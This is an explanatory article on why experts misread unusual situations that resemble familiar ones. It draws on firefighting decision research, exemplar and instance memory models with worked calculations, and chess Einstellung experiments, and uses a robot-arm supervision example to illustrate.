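# Misrecognition by experts when atypical situations resemble familiar ones

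## What does it mean for an expert to misrecognise a situation?

Misrecognition means mistaking a situation for a familiar kind and acting on that mistake. Anyone can do this, but experts are of particular interest because in many trades they work largely by recognising situations, and since they are usually right, they get little warning when they are wrong. Most of the research comes from psychology, medicine and aviation, with a small recent contribution from studies of people who supervise robots.

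In an invented example, an operator is watching a robot arm over a video link. The arm has been instructed to pick up a cup, and it stops a few centimetres above one. The operator has seen the gripper hover, line up and close hundreds of times, and so waits. This time the controller is steering the arm towards a jar just behind the cup, and after the pause the arm reaches past the cup and knocks it off the table. Unlike in the earlier cases, the gripper had opened wider than a cup requires, and this was visible on the screen from the beginning.

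A look-alike situation, such as the pause above the cup, is unusual but shares most of its visible cues with a common situation that has a different cause or needs a different response. A discriminating cue, such as the width of the gripper, distinguishes the look-alike from the common situation.

The controller in the example is a learned policy, which turns sensor input, and often an instruction in words, into actions. Engineers train it on data, often recordings of people doing the task, instead of writing out its movements. A remote operator supervises a robot or vehicle from a distance and advises it or takes control when it has trouble. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) simulated that job in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. Their 27 participants used a screen with a map, camera feeds and status messages to watch a tracked robot explore tunnels.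 They could step in once per run by marking a point for the robot to drive to. Because the robot navigated from a map it built as it went, the study is much more relevant to the operator in the cup example than to the policy.

### How recognition produces a decision

The best-known account of expert recognition comes from firefighting. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' service about difficult incidents, most of them recent. They identified 156 moments at which an officer could have acted differently. The officers rarely remembered making a choice. In 127 cases, they saw the situation as a familiar type and responded in the usual way for that type. They consciously weighed options in 18 cases and had to devise a course of action in the other 11.

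From these interviews the researchers built the recognition-primed decision model. Its steps run roughly as follows.

1. The person takes in cues, such as the colour of smoke or the age of a building.
2. The cues match a known type. The type is usually a blend of many past cases; the interviewers probed for single remembered incidents and found only three.
3. The type brings expectations about what should happen next, and it marks some cues as worth watching.
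4. It also brings a typical action. If there is time, the person imagines carrying it out, then goes ahead, adjusts it, or drops it for the next most typical one.
5. Events either bear out the expectations or fail to. A failure should send the person back to look at the situation again.

The last step guards against misrecognition, and it works best when the expectation is definite. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander aimed hoses at what he took to be the seat of the fire. If he had been right, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It did not change, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. In a 1995 keynote, *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, Klein described how a firefighter has a story that explains the event and must replace it when evidence does not fit.

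The study that produced the figure of 127 in 156 is good evidence that experts rely on matching, but it provides no evidence of how often the match misleads them. The researchers were explicitly studying how commanders decided, not whether they decided correctly, though they noted errors of judgement in some incidents. They interviewed no novices, and their data are recollections, coded without a formal test of whether two coders would agree.

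### Where a look-alike gets through

A look-alike causes the error at the second step. It shares the cues that the person has learned to rely on in the common situation, so it fits the wrong type well. The later steps then follow correctly from that mistake. For example, the operator's decision to wait would be right if the situation were a grasping hesitation.

Checking expectations against what happens can only help if the person expects something that differs between the two situations. The operator expects the gripper to hover for a moment, and it does, because an arm on its way to the jar also hovers. The operator's expectations don't fail until the cup has already fallen to the floor.

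In one of the fireground incidents, a firefighter led a crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the rear and directed water at it. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming very hot while staying oddly quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. He had misrecognised the situation as an ordinary house fire, which gave him expectations about water, heat and noise. He escaped because he noticed that the fire did not match them, even though he never identified the right type of situation.

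Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, count the ability to sense an anomaly as a mark of expertise. They also warn that people have no inner signal that distinguishes sound intuitions from unsound ones, and that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, regardless of its quality. If so, atypical situations that resemble familiar ones should produce confident errors, because their visible cues are consistent with each other.

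One fire in the same set of interviews, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week, and nobody on the scene had met anything like it. The officers weighed options or devised something new at 12 of its 22 decision points, compared with 17 of 134 in all the other incidents. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) leaves this fire out of its count as untypical and of little use for training. But the fire suggests that experts do stop and work things out when a situation is plainly strange, though these officers also had more time and were deciding in groups. An atypical situation that resembles a familiar one doesn't look strange, so it doesn't prompt experts to stop in this way.

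### Neighbouring errors

Misrecognition differs from a slip, which Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines as performing an action that one did not intend. In one of Norman's examples, a driver sets out for the fish store, follows his usual route and arrives home without fish. The driver knew where he was meant to be going, whereas the operator at the cup did what the operator intended. The literature does not draw this boundary consistently. Norman classes "mode errors" as slips, although in a mode error the person misclassifies the situation and then acts as intended, for instance by typing text into an editor that is waiting for commands. Under the definition used here, mode errors are misrecognition.

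In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason (2008) defines mistakes in a way that fits this subject more closely. A mistake is an action that goes as planned when the plan is wrong, and one kind is applying a normally good rule after missing signs that it doesn't apply. His example is a family doctor who, during a flu epidemic, fails to identify meningitis in a feverish child whose illness resembles flu.

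Reason separates such mistakes from those caused by a lack of knowledge, as when a junior doctor does not realise that patients with kidney disease need a different dose. A rough test is whether the person would know what to do if told what the situation was. The family doctor would know how to respond to meningitis, but the junior doctor would still get the dose wrong after being told that the patient has kidney disease. Klein makes a similar division in his keynote. Among 25 poor decisions, the most common cause was inexperience. A rarer cause was that the decision maker had all the information but misread the situation and explained away each clue that did not fit. The test is harder to apply when a failure is new to everybody, because no one has the right type in memory. Misrecognition is still possible then, since a person can accept an old type when the right answer is "none of these".

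Of the errors related to misrecognition, not noticing is the hardest to rule out, because the two can look identical from outside. Radiologists have gone furthest in separating them. In *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019) describe three types of missed lesion, distinguished by eye movements. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the lesion. In a recognition error, they rest on it too briefly to take in its features, with a threshold of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds depending on the type of image. In a decision error, the reader looks for long enough but dismisses the lesion as unimportant. Despite the name "recognition error", only the decision error comes close to misrecognition as defined here. Most studies and all routine practice lack eye tracking, so published counts of missed findings usually mix all three types.

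Two further effects overlap with misrecognition but are distinct from it. In the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution keeps a person from finding a better one, even if they have understood the problem correctly. In plan continuation bias, a person continues with a plan after the conditions it suited have changed.

### Who counts as an expert

An expert here is someone whose skill at a task clearly exceeds that of most people who do it. Few studies measure that skill directly. Chess is an exception because players have ratings based on their results against other rated players, and Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet used these ratings in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*. The average rating is 1500 and the standard deviation is 200, so a Candidate Master, three standard deviations above average, has the same level of skill in any study.

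Other fields use proxies for expertise. Klein and his co-workers used rank and length of service. *Expert and competent non-expert visual cues during simulated diagnosis in intensive care* (2014) grouped 18 doctors by the seniority of their posts, on the reasoning that a senior post reflects a long record of accurate work. Waite and colleagues object that radiology also infers expertise from title, training and years. For pilots, the usual measures are licences and flight hours. Advanced licences are associated with fewer errors, but *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* (2023) points out that they cannot rank pilots within one airline who all hold the same licence. The label is broadest in sport, where the "experts" in the 28 studies reviewed by *Neural Efficiency in Athletes* (2021) ranged from college players to Olympic gold medallists. Expertise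 can also be assessed with a knowledge test. Jiang and colleagues gave their robot operators a quiz for this purpose, but grouped them by self-reported background, which classed five of the 27 as experienced.

These measures are not interchangeable. Years and hours measure exposure, mostly to routine cases, and two people with equal exposure can differ greatly in skill. A knowledge test shows that someone can describe a failure, but not that they would spot it on a screen. The choice of measure also affects how a poor result for experts should be interpreted. If doctors with thirty years' service do worse than doctors with five, the cause might be recognition, but it might equally be age or out-of-date training. These other causes are less likely to explain a difference between groups compared by current rating.

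Experts' skills are also narrower than their job titles suggest. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is typical. For example, an auditor may be expert with accounts receivable but poor at detecting fraud. Similarly, an operator with years of experience on tunnel vehicles may be close to a novice at operating an arm.

### Four claims, and the comparison each one needs

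"Experts get fooled by look-alikes" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

1. Experts err on look-alikes. A study of experts alone can show this, and so can a single well-documented accident.
2. Experts err more on look-alikes than on typical cases. This needs experts reading both kinds of case, with the cases otherwise as similar as possible.
3. Experts err more on look-alikes than novices do. This needs novices on the same cases. Such a result is a reversal: more experienced people doing worse than less experienced people on the same material.
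4. Experts reach the wrong reading sooner than novices do. This also needs novices on the same cases, plus a record of when each person settled on a reading.

The gap between claims 2 and 3 is where most confusion is likely to arise. The following figures are invented.

| Wrong readings per 100 cases | Typical cases | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5 | 30 |
| Novices | 30 | 45 |

Experts make six times as many errors on look-alikes as on typical cases, while novices make only one and a half times as many. Experts are still the better choice for both kinds of case, since even on look-alikes they make 30 errors per 100, compared with 45 for novices. That novices also do worse on look-alikes suggests that part of the experts' extra error comes from these cases being harder for everyone.

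Speed is separate from accuracy. Experts could settle on the wrong reading within one second, correct it within three, and still finish before novices who took ten seconds to form any view. A fair test of claim 4 would therefore report what share of each group held the wrong reading at successive moments, rather than only comparing average times among those who ended up wrong.

An experiment would also have to time the operator's reading of the situation separately from their response. In Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study, the experienced operators intervened later than the novices, and their comments suggest they were giving the robot a chance to recover on its own. The operator at the cup also waited, after deciding at once what was happening. A log of interventions would record that operator as slow. To catch the early misreading, an experimenter would have to stop the video partway through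 and ask the operator what the arm was doing.

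## Why can the same learning make recognition both faster and wrong?

Klein's account of recognition includes a step in which cues match a known type, but it does not explain how memory does the matching. Psychologists who study categorisation have built quantitative models of that step. In the models described here, practice adds memories, which make recognition faster but can also outweigh the one cue that marks a case as different.

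### Comparing a new case with stored ones

In an exemplar model, people store the individual cases they have met, rather than reducing a category to a rule or an average, and classify a new case by its similarity to all of them. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky published the standard version, the generalized context model, in 1986.

The model treats each case as a point in a space whose dimensions are features, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. The distance between cases x and y is

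d = √( Σ w·(x − y)² )

where the sum runs over the features and w is the attention the person gives to each one. The weights add up to 1, so extra attention to one feature comes at the expense of the others. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance:

s = exp(−c·d)

An identical case has a similarity of 1. The constant c is the person's sensitivity. *Short-Term Memory Scanning Viewed as Exemplar-Based Categorization* (Nosofsky, Little and colleagues, 2011) explains that the higher c is, the easier it is to tell close neighbours apart. The model then adds up the new case's similarity to every stored case in each category. If the totals are S(A) and S(B), the probability of choosing A is S(A) / (S(A) + S(B)).

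Because the model sums over memories, many partial matches can beat a few perfect ones.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and not fitted to data. Suppose a robot arm has a familiar fault, hesitating before a grasp, and a rare one, heading for the wrong object. The operator now sees the rare fault, which matches the stored cases of that fault exactly (d = 0) and differs from the stored hesitations by one cue, the width of the gripper (d = 1).

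| | Familiar memories | Rare memories | c | Summed similarity, familiar | Summed similarity, rare | Probability of "familiar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.23 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Expert, same sensitivity | 1,000 | 5 | 1.5 | 223 | 5 | 0.98 |
| Expert who weights the cue heavily | 1,000 | 5 | 6 | 2.48 | 5 | 0.33 |

The first expert has seen the rare fault five times as often as the novice and still misreads it far more often. This is a reversal. The second expert has exactly the same memories but gives the gripper's width much more weight, and does better than the novice. (Strictly, attention to one cue lengthens d, whereas sensitivity raises c. Only their product matters here, so the example puts both into c.)

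The general rule follows from setting the two totals against each other. The wrong reading is the likelier one when

N(familiar) · exp(−c·d) > N(rare)

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln( N(familiar) / N(rare) ) > c·d

For the novice, ln 10 is 2.3, which exceeds 1.5. For the experts, ln 200 is 5.3, which exceeds 1.5 but not 6. Each time the ratio of familiar to rare cases rises tenfold, c·d must increase by 2.3 to keep the odds the same.

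The odds in this rule depend on the ratio of familiar to rare memories, not on the total amount of experience. An expert with 1,000 familiar and 100 rare memories would have the novice's odds, 0.69, at the same sensitivity. So the reversal depends on the assumption that the ratio rises over a career, from 10:1 to 200:1. That would happen if training showed rare faults more often than the job does, which seems plausible but will vary by trade. The example also treats all memories as equally strong. The model allows stronger memories for recent or striking cases, but each of the expert's five rare memories would have to be about 45 times as strong as a familiar one to make the odds even.

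In laboratory tasks, people do not always favour the more frequent category. The Psychonomic Society's *Don’t think too much … it might make you irrational* describes a task in which people learn which pairs of symptoms go with which disease, and some pairs appear three times as often as others. One symptom occurs in both diseases, a second only in the common disease and a third only in the rare one. When people then see the second and third together, they tend to diagnose the rare disease. If they attended equally to all symptoms, that pair would be equally similar to both diseases, so summed similarity would favour the common one by three to one. A natural explanation is that people learned to give more weight to the symptom that distinguishes the rare disease. Lenard Dome and Andy Wills found that the effect was smaller when people had to do a second mental task simultaneously, so the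 extra weighting may take effort that a busy person cannot always make. The three-to-one ratio, learned in a single session, is also far smaller than 200 to 1.

### Why more memories mean faster answers

The exemplar model in this form predicts which choices people make but not how long they take. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) supplied an account of timing. Logan assumed that attending to something is enough to store it, that attending to it again is enough to retrieve what was stored, and that memory keeps each encounter as a separate instance. A beginner starts with a general method that works but is slow, which Logan calls an algorithm. For example, children adding 4 and 3 count upwards at first, but after enough practice they remember the answer.

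Each time, the stored instances race against one another and against the algorithm, and the first to finish determines the response. Practice doesn't make any single memory faster, but it adds more of them, which makes it more likely that one will be retrieved very quickly.

How much faster depends on how retrieval times vary. Logan worked through the case of a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve that, for suitable shapes, resembles real response times. The probability that one instance has not finished by time t is exp(−(t/a)^k), where a sets the scale and k the shape. The probability that none of n independent instances has finished is that expression multiplied by itself n times:

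exp(−n·(t/a)^k)

This is another Weibull curve of the same shape, with its scale and mean both divided by n^(1/k). With k = 2, a hundred times more instances divide the mean retrieval time by 10, the square root of 100. In the worked example, that is the expert's advantage in retrieving a memory of the familiar fault. With k = 1, the mean would be divided by 100, but the speed-ups measured in experiments on practice are usually less steep than that.

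The algorithm matters to misrecognition because a slow, general analysis might have detected the gripper's width. Logan simulated races between algorithms and memories of various speeds. Averaged across these simulations, the algorithm still won 21% of the time after 16 encounters with an item and 16% after 32. The algorithm ran in every race, but when it lost, it finished too late to affect the answer.

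Some evidence does not favour a race between working out an answer and remembering it. Rickard had people practise made-up arithmetic problems, and they had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. Logan's instance theory implies that response times should fall along one smooth curve, approximately a power function. Rickard found that the power function held within each strategy but not across the whole of practice, and concluded that the results did not support the theory. Logan and Rickard disagree about how people change from working out answers to remembering them, but both accept that the change takes place and that remembering is faster.

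A bigger limitation is that instance theory, taken strictly, does not explain why an expert would misread a look-alike. The theory holds that learning is specific to the item practised, and Logan expects it to transfer poorly to new items. A look-alike is a new item, so there should be nothing to retrieve and the algorithm should take over. The theory predicts fast errors only if the person stored the familiar cases without the discriminating cue, leaving nothing in memory to distinguish the new case from them.

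### The random walk

Nosofsky and Thomas Palmeri closed that gap in 1997 with the exemplar-based random walk model. In *An Exemplar-Based Random Walk Model of Perceptual Categorization*, Palmeri describes it as combining elements of Nosofsky's 1986 model with Logan's theory. Stored cases race, as in Logan's theory, but those more similar to the new case run faster, so a near match can win. The model also differs from Logan's theory by combining the results of several races. Each winner moves a counter one step towards its own category, and the person responds when the counter reaches a threshold on either side.

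Nosofsky and Alfonso-Reese (1999), in *Effects of similarity and practice on speeded classification response times and accuracies*, give the equations. The probability that a step goes towards category A is

p = (S(A) + b) / (S(A) + S(B) + 2b)

where b stands for background noise in memory. Without the noise, this is the exemplar model's choice rule again, now applied to each step. The expected duration of a step is

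a + 1 / (S(A) + S(B) + 2b)

where a is a fixed time for reading off the category of the retrieved case. Practice therefore speeds up responses in two ways. Memories come to outnumber the noise, so the counter takes a straighter path, and each race is also over sooner.

Running the worked example through this model, with no noise and a threshold three steps away on each side, gives the following.

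| | Probability that a step favours "familiar" | Probability of ending at "familiar" | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.69 | 0.92 | 6.6 |
| Expert, same sensitivity | 0.98 | over 0.999 | 3.1 |
| Expert who weights the cue heavily | 0.33 | 0.11 | 7.0 |

The expert with ordinary sensitivity reaches the wrong reading in about half as many steps as the novice. In 94% of such cases, the expert retrieves no memory of the rare fault before the counter reaches "familiar", compared with 33% for the novice. Nothing in the process would alert the expert to the error. The expert who weights the cue heavily retrieves conflicting memories, so takes about as many steps as the novice, and usually reaches the right reading.

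When most of a person's memories favor the wrong answer, retrieving more of them before responding makes an error more likely. The novice's error rate would be 69% if the novice responded to the first memory retrieved, and waiting until one answer leads by three retrievals raises it to 92%. A different kind of evidence, such as another look at the gripper, would help.

### How well does the model fit real learners?

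Nosofsky and Alfonso-Reese tested the random walk model on undergraduates who sorted 12 reddish colours into two categories as fast as they could without making errors. They saw each colour 32 times and got feedback every time. The main analysis covered 76 people, including everyone who had competed for a cash prize but only about the top third of the others, many of whom had barely learned the task. The model accounted for 94% of the variance in average response times and 96% of the variance in accuracy. Among those competing for the prize, responses sped up from 854 to 702 milliseconds between the first and last quarters of practice, while accuracy rose from 82% to 92%.

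The best-fitting sensitivity was 1.56. Its closeness to the 1.5 in the worked example means nothing, because sensitivity depends on how one scales the distances. The comparison between learners is more informative. Sensitivity was 1.57 in the two better groups and 0.95 in the weakest, which also had much more background noise.

The fit also suggests that most of the gain in speed from practice came from needing fewer steps. Converted into milliseconds, the fixed part of each step was about 113, while retrieval took at most about 12, so even a tenfold cut in retrieval time would barely shorten the overall response time. This split is rough because the model's parameters partly trade off against each other, but it suggests that an expert's speed on a look-alike would depend mainly on how strongly the retrieved memories agree.

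Two of the colours were similar shades of tan, the closest the experiment came to look-alikes. They were the only colours on which errors were faster than correct answers: 992 against 1,095 milliseconds for one and 1,128 against 1,219 for the other, early in practice. Nosofsky and Alfonso-Reese suspect that the cause was growing caution rather than fast misrecognition. People may have noticed they were getting the tans wrong and begun to demand more evidence for them, which would make their early responses both faster and less accurate than their later ones. This fits the finding that response times for the tans barely changed between the first and second quarters of practice, while times for most other colours fell.

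Accuracy on the tans rose from about 55% to about 80%, so practice made these look-alikes easier. The threshold rule predicts this, since every colour appeared equally often, a ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The experiment is good evidence for the way the model handles speed, but without an imbalance in experience, it does not test whether a large one produces misreadings.

These students were not experts either. Annis and Palmeri, in *Modeling Memory Dynamics in Visual Expertise*, came closer to studying experts by testing 54 birdwatchers. They measured the birdwatchers' skill by asking them to judge whether two pictures showed the same species. The birdwatchers then saw a long series of bird and car pictures and judged whether each had appeared before. Those with more bird expertise were more accurate with birds but not with cars. When Annis and Palmeri fitted a model that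 took its account of memory from the random walk, greater expertise was associated with stronger and more distinct memories. The dissertation *Modeling the Dynamics and Representations of Real-World Visual Expertise*, which also used birdwatchers, attributed most of the difference between levels of expertise to how fast people accumulate evidence.

The weight of stored cases and the sharpness of the differences between them have opposite effects in the worked example, and both seem to grow with real expertise. These studies do not show which grows faster for a rare case that resembles a common one. In Annis and Palmeri's memory task, participants judged whether a picture had appeared before and did not have to tell a common species from a rare lookalike.

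### A fault with no stored case

If a fault is new to everyone, nobody has a correct memory to retrieve, so a person can be right only by deciding that the case is none of the known ones. The simplest way to include this in the calculation is to replace the rare fault's total with a constant of 1 for "unknown". The novice's probability of answering "familiar" stays at 0.69. The probability is now 0.996 for the expert with ordinary sensitivity and 0.71 for the expert who weights the cue heavily.

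The last figure is the most worrying, because this expert was right two times in three when the fault was merely rare. The threshold rule is now ln N(familiar) > c·d, so the total amount of experience matters. An expert with 1,000 familiar memories needs c·d above 6.9 to have a better than even chance of answering "unknown", and about 6.1 to match the novice.

These results depend heavily on the constant. Nosofsky, Little and colleagues use a similar one to model how people judge whether an item was on a short list they have just seen. In their model, "background elements" race against the stored items, and each win for the background moves a counter towards "new". But they assume that people learn a suitable background strength through experience, so that the background beats the memories when an item is new and loses when it is old. If the expert's background had grown a hundredfold along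 with the familiar memories, the probability of misreading would be 0.69 at ordinary sensitivity and only 0.02 at high sensitivity.

It is therefore pessimistic to assume that the constant stays fixed and optimistic to assume that people adjust it fully. In the list experiment, half the test items were new, so people had many chances to find the right setting. Someone who sees hundreds of familiar faults for each new one has far fewer chances, particularly if nobody tells them afterwards which faults were new. How well experts can judge that they have never seen something before cannot be determined from the models and has to be tested.

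### The case for finer distinctions

Chunking theory, which William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973, holds that experts acquire a large store of chunks, groups of features that practice has made familiar enough to use as a unit. Template theory, which Fernand Gobet and Simon developed later, adds that some chunks grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A chess player could recognise a type of position from the core and quickly fill in where the remaining pieces stand.

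Computer versions of these theories store chunks in a discrimination network, which sorts a pattern by running a series of tests on its features. Learning adds tests, which separate patterns that once ended up in the same place. Experience therefore divides the category as well as adding examples of the familiar fault. An operator who has learned to check the gripper's width would sort "pausing with a normal grip" and "pausing with a wide grip" into different places, no matter how many memories of the first kind they had.

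*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) describes two conflicting views of expertise. Theories of automatic skill, including Logan's, suggest that the general features of a task can trigger a practised response that is then hard to control. Chunking and template theories suggest that experts notice finer details than weaker players, have more responses to choose from and can look further ahead, so they should be harder to mislead. The paper's chess experiments partly supported both views. A familiar solution kept even experts from finding a better one, but the effect was weaker in stronger players.

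Gobet, Campitelli and Lane also argue, in *Computational models of the development of perceptual expertise*, that exemplar-type models miss much of what expertise is, because they mostly deal with skills that nearly everyone has, such as recognising faces, or with a few hours' laboratory practice. They point instead to CHREST, a chunking program that reproduces the eye movements and memory performance of chess players from novice to grandmaster. Their objection about practice is fair for the colour experiment, but less so for the later work on birdwatchers. But CHREST's success with eye movements and memory for positions does not show that it is right about look-alikes.

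Finer distinctions protect people only if they are relevant. Something has to prompt a network to add a test for the gripper's width, and in ordinary work it is usually a mistake followed by feedback. If width has never mattered before, an expert may have hundreds of fine distinctions about hesitations and none about width. The protection should therefore be strongest for look-alikes that the expert has met and been corrected on, and weakest for new faults.

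### What would tell the two accounts apart

Showing that experts do well on look-alikes would not by itself count against exemplar models, because one can always raise the sensitivity parameter c until the model fits. Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of “multiple-system” phenomena in perceptual categorization*, show that a single exemplar model can reproduce many results that other researchers had taken as evidence for rules or prototypes. A fair test has to measure sensitivity separately and then predict the misreadings from it. The same-or-different task that Annis and Palmeri used for bird species would do this if the pairs consisted of familiar faults and their look-alikes. It would also help to test whether people know the cues that distinguish the two.

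The most direct experiment would vary only how often people see the familiar fault. Two groups would learn the rare fault equally well, and then one group would see a hundred extra familiar cases. If sensitivity stays the same, the exemplar account predicts that this group will misread the rare fault more often and more quickly, by an amount we can calculate in advance. The chunking account predicts that the extra cases will do no harm once people have learned the distinction. In *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel have already varied the distribution of training examples for novices learning to classify pictures of rocks, so the method is practical with realistic material.

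The pattern of errors should also differ. If people sum similarities, misreadings should fall smoothly as more cues separate the look-alike from the familiar case. If they run through learned tests, one cue should be enough for those who have the test, and several unfamiliar cues may not help those who lack it. Eye tracking would help distinguish these accounts. An expert who never looks at the gripper may have no test for its width. But the chunking account could not easily explain an expert who looks at the gripper long enough to take in its width and still answers "hesitation", despite easily telling the two widths apart in a separate task.

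## How does a familiar solution keep strong chess players from seeing a better one?

In chess, psychologists can show players of known rating two positions that differ in a single detail. Much of this work concerns the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution blocks a better one.

### Luchins's water jugs

The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with arithmetic puzzles. Volunteers had to work out how to measure a quantity of water using three unmarked jugs. In an example from *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

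The volunteers solved five introductory problems with this method. The next two, the critical problems, allowed either the same method or a much shorter one. For instance, with jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the practised method gives 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, but 23 − 3 is enough. The last, the extinction problem, had only the short solution. According to Bilalić and colleagues, over 80% of the volunteers missed the short method on the critical problems, and 64% then failed the extinction problem. In a control group that skipped the introductory problems, 5% failed it.

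Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found that more practice made students less likely to use the short method. Luchins had said that one introductory problem had as much effect as many, though he gave no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. Without practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first two critical problems, compared with 22% after one practice problem and 7% after 40. On the extinction problem, success held up through ten practice problems, then fell to 75% after 20 and 43% after 40.

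An exemplar model would predict something like this. But the students who solved 40 problems had also been working longest and may have been bored or tired, and each group had only about 14 people. Solving 40 jug problems also doesn't make anyone an expert, so to study experts, researchers needed people who had spent years learning the familiar solution.

### Saariluoma's chess version

Pertti Saariluoma applied the design to chess in 1990. He gave 12 players four positions that they could win by smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which the king's own pieces block its escape. A fifth position allowed a smothered mate but also two shorter wins, and ten of the 12 players missed both shorter wins. The exceptions were a master and a grandmaster. The players then practised one of the two shorter wins and saw the fifth position again. They found the win they had practised and overlooked the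 other.

Bilalić and colleagues point out that Saariluoma left out the extinction problem, a position in which only the shorter win works, so players who missed the shorter win in his other positions may not have known it. He also told them to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which gave them a reason to stop at the first one. Most of the players were not very strong; only three had ratings above 2100.

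Another of his experiments was better controlled. Two matched groups of six players saw similar positions, but for one group he had moved a piece to rule out the familiar solution. The best solution made up 11% of choices when the familiar one was available and 69% when it was not. This suggests that the familiar solution kept players from choosing the best one. But the two groups had different players, so the experiment could not show that someone who missed the best solution could have found it.

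### Two positions that differ by one bishop

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet added the missing control. In their first experiment, they tested 34 experts: 6 grandmasters, 6 international masters, 11 masters and 11 candidate masters. Each player thought aloud while looking for White's shortest way to win, with no time limit.

The first position contains two forced wins. One is a smothered mate in five moves, in which White gives up the queen to draw a black rook onto the king's last escape square and then mates with a knight. Players learn this pattern early, partly because it is so striking. The other is a less familiar mate in three moves. Both begin with the same queen check and diverge on White's second move.

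The second position is identical except that one black bishop stands on a different square. From there it guards the square the knight needs, so the smothered mate fails but the three-move mate still works. Players who missed the three-move mate in the first position then tried the second position.

All the grandmasters found the three-move mate in the first position, as did half the international masters, two of the masters (18%) and none of the candidate masters. All 23 players who missed it found it in the second position, so they can't have missed it for lack of knowledge.

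Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. Those who found the shorter mate took a median of 7 to 10 seconds, depending on their level. Those who did not find it gave up after 8 or 9 seconds. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the stronger players did not succeed by trying harder, since they searched no longer than the others.

That seems right as a comparison between players, but it doesn't show that a longer search wouldn't have helped. In their later review, Bilalić and colleagues mention another group of experts who saw only the second position and took 37 seconds on average to find the three-move mate. That time includes taking in the position and ruling out the smothered mate, so it isn't directly comparable with a search that began after the player had found one solution. Still, 8 seconds looks short, and some of the candidate masters may have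 missed the better mate mainly because they stopped searching early once they had a good solution.

The study gives convincing evidence that stronger players are more likely to find the shorter mate, but its evidence that grandmasters are immune to the familiar solution is less convincing. All the grandmasters found the shorter mate, but there were only six of them. The researchers' statistical model, fitted to all 34 players, gives a typical grandmaster a 64% chance of finding it. At that rate, all six would find it about 7% of the time.

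### What "three standard deviations" means

The researchers expressed the strength of the effect as a loss of skill on the rating scale. They gave the second position, which had no smothered mate, to 24 weaker players from three rating classes: Class A (two standard deviations above the average), Class B (one above), and Class C (average). For each expert group, they then looked for the weaker group whose success rate without the familiar solution matched the experts' rate with it.

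A second experiment repeated the comparison with 36 new experts and the same weaker players, using four positions in which the familiar move and the best move differed from the start. Players had five minutes to find "the best move", which is closer to what they do in a real game. Again, every expert who missed the best move found it after the researchers removed the familiar alternative.

| Experts with the familiar solution, compared with weaker players without it | First experiment | Second experiment |
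|---|---|---|
| International masters and Class A | 50% and 63% | 92% and 91% (grandmasters included among the experts) |
| Masters and Class B | 18% and 13% | 69% and 66% |
| Candidate masters and Class C | 0% and 0% | 35% and 47% |

In each row, the two groups are about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, apart. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3 points in 100 games. So with a familiar solution available, the experts performed like players they would almost always beat.

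The figure is rough because the weaker groups had eight players each, and a match of 0% with 0% shows very little, since any group weak enough to fail completely would have matched the candidate masters. The figure also doesn't describe all experts, as the grandmasters in the first experiment showed no measurable loss. It applies only to success on these problems, not to how well a master plays the rest of a game after seeing a smothered mate.

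The effect also depends on how hard the better solution is to find. The second experiment included a fifth, easier position, in which every expert found the best move despite the familiar one. Fewer than half the Class C players did, although all of them could find it once the familiar move was gone. The effect is therefore strongest in players who can find the better solution but not easily, and which players those are depends on the problem.

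### Seeing the better move first

In the second experiment, unlike in the first, some experts saw the best move immediately, before the supposedly familiar one. This happened in 50% of cases among grandmasters and international masters, 25% among masters and 9% among candidate masters.

Stronger players did better even when the best move did not come to mind at once, which suggests that familiarity with the move was not their only advantage. In such cases, the top group eventually found the best move 11 times out of 12, the masters 13 out of 24 and the candidate masters 11 out of 32. These counts exclude one position in which nobody saw the best move immediately.

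These immediate discoveries are hard to explain with the simple race between memories in Logan's theory. If players have stored far more examples of the familiar solution, they should nearly always retrieve one of those first. Bilalić and colleagues think template theory explains the result better, because it holds that experts recognise positions by fine details. An exemplar model with high sensitivity could probably explain it too.

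The third experiment was designed to equalise familiarity more closely. All 12 players specialised in the same line of play, and each saw three positions from it. In the first, Black's standard plan, a pawn advance, is correct. In the second, a white bishop stands on a different square, and specialists know that the plan then fails. Every player solved both. In the third, the bishop is still on the square that normally rules out the plan, but a white knight has also moved, which makes the plan work again.

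Four of the five grandmasters found the right plan in the third position, but none of the seven masters and candidate masters did. Most players mentioned the plan but rejected it. The strongest players were also dissatisfied with the alternatives, so they went back to the plan and discovered what the knight's move had changed.

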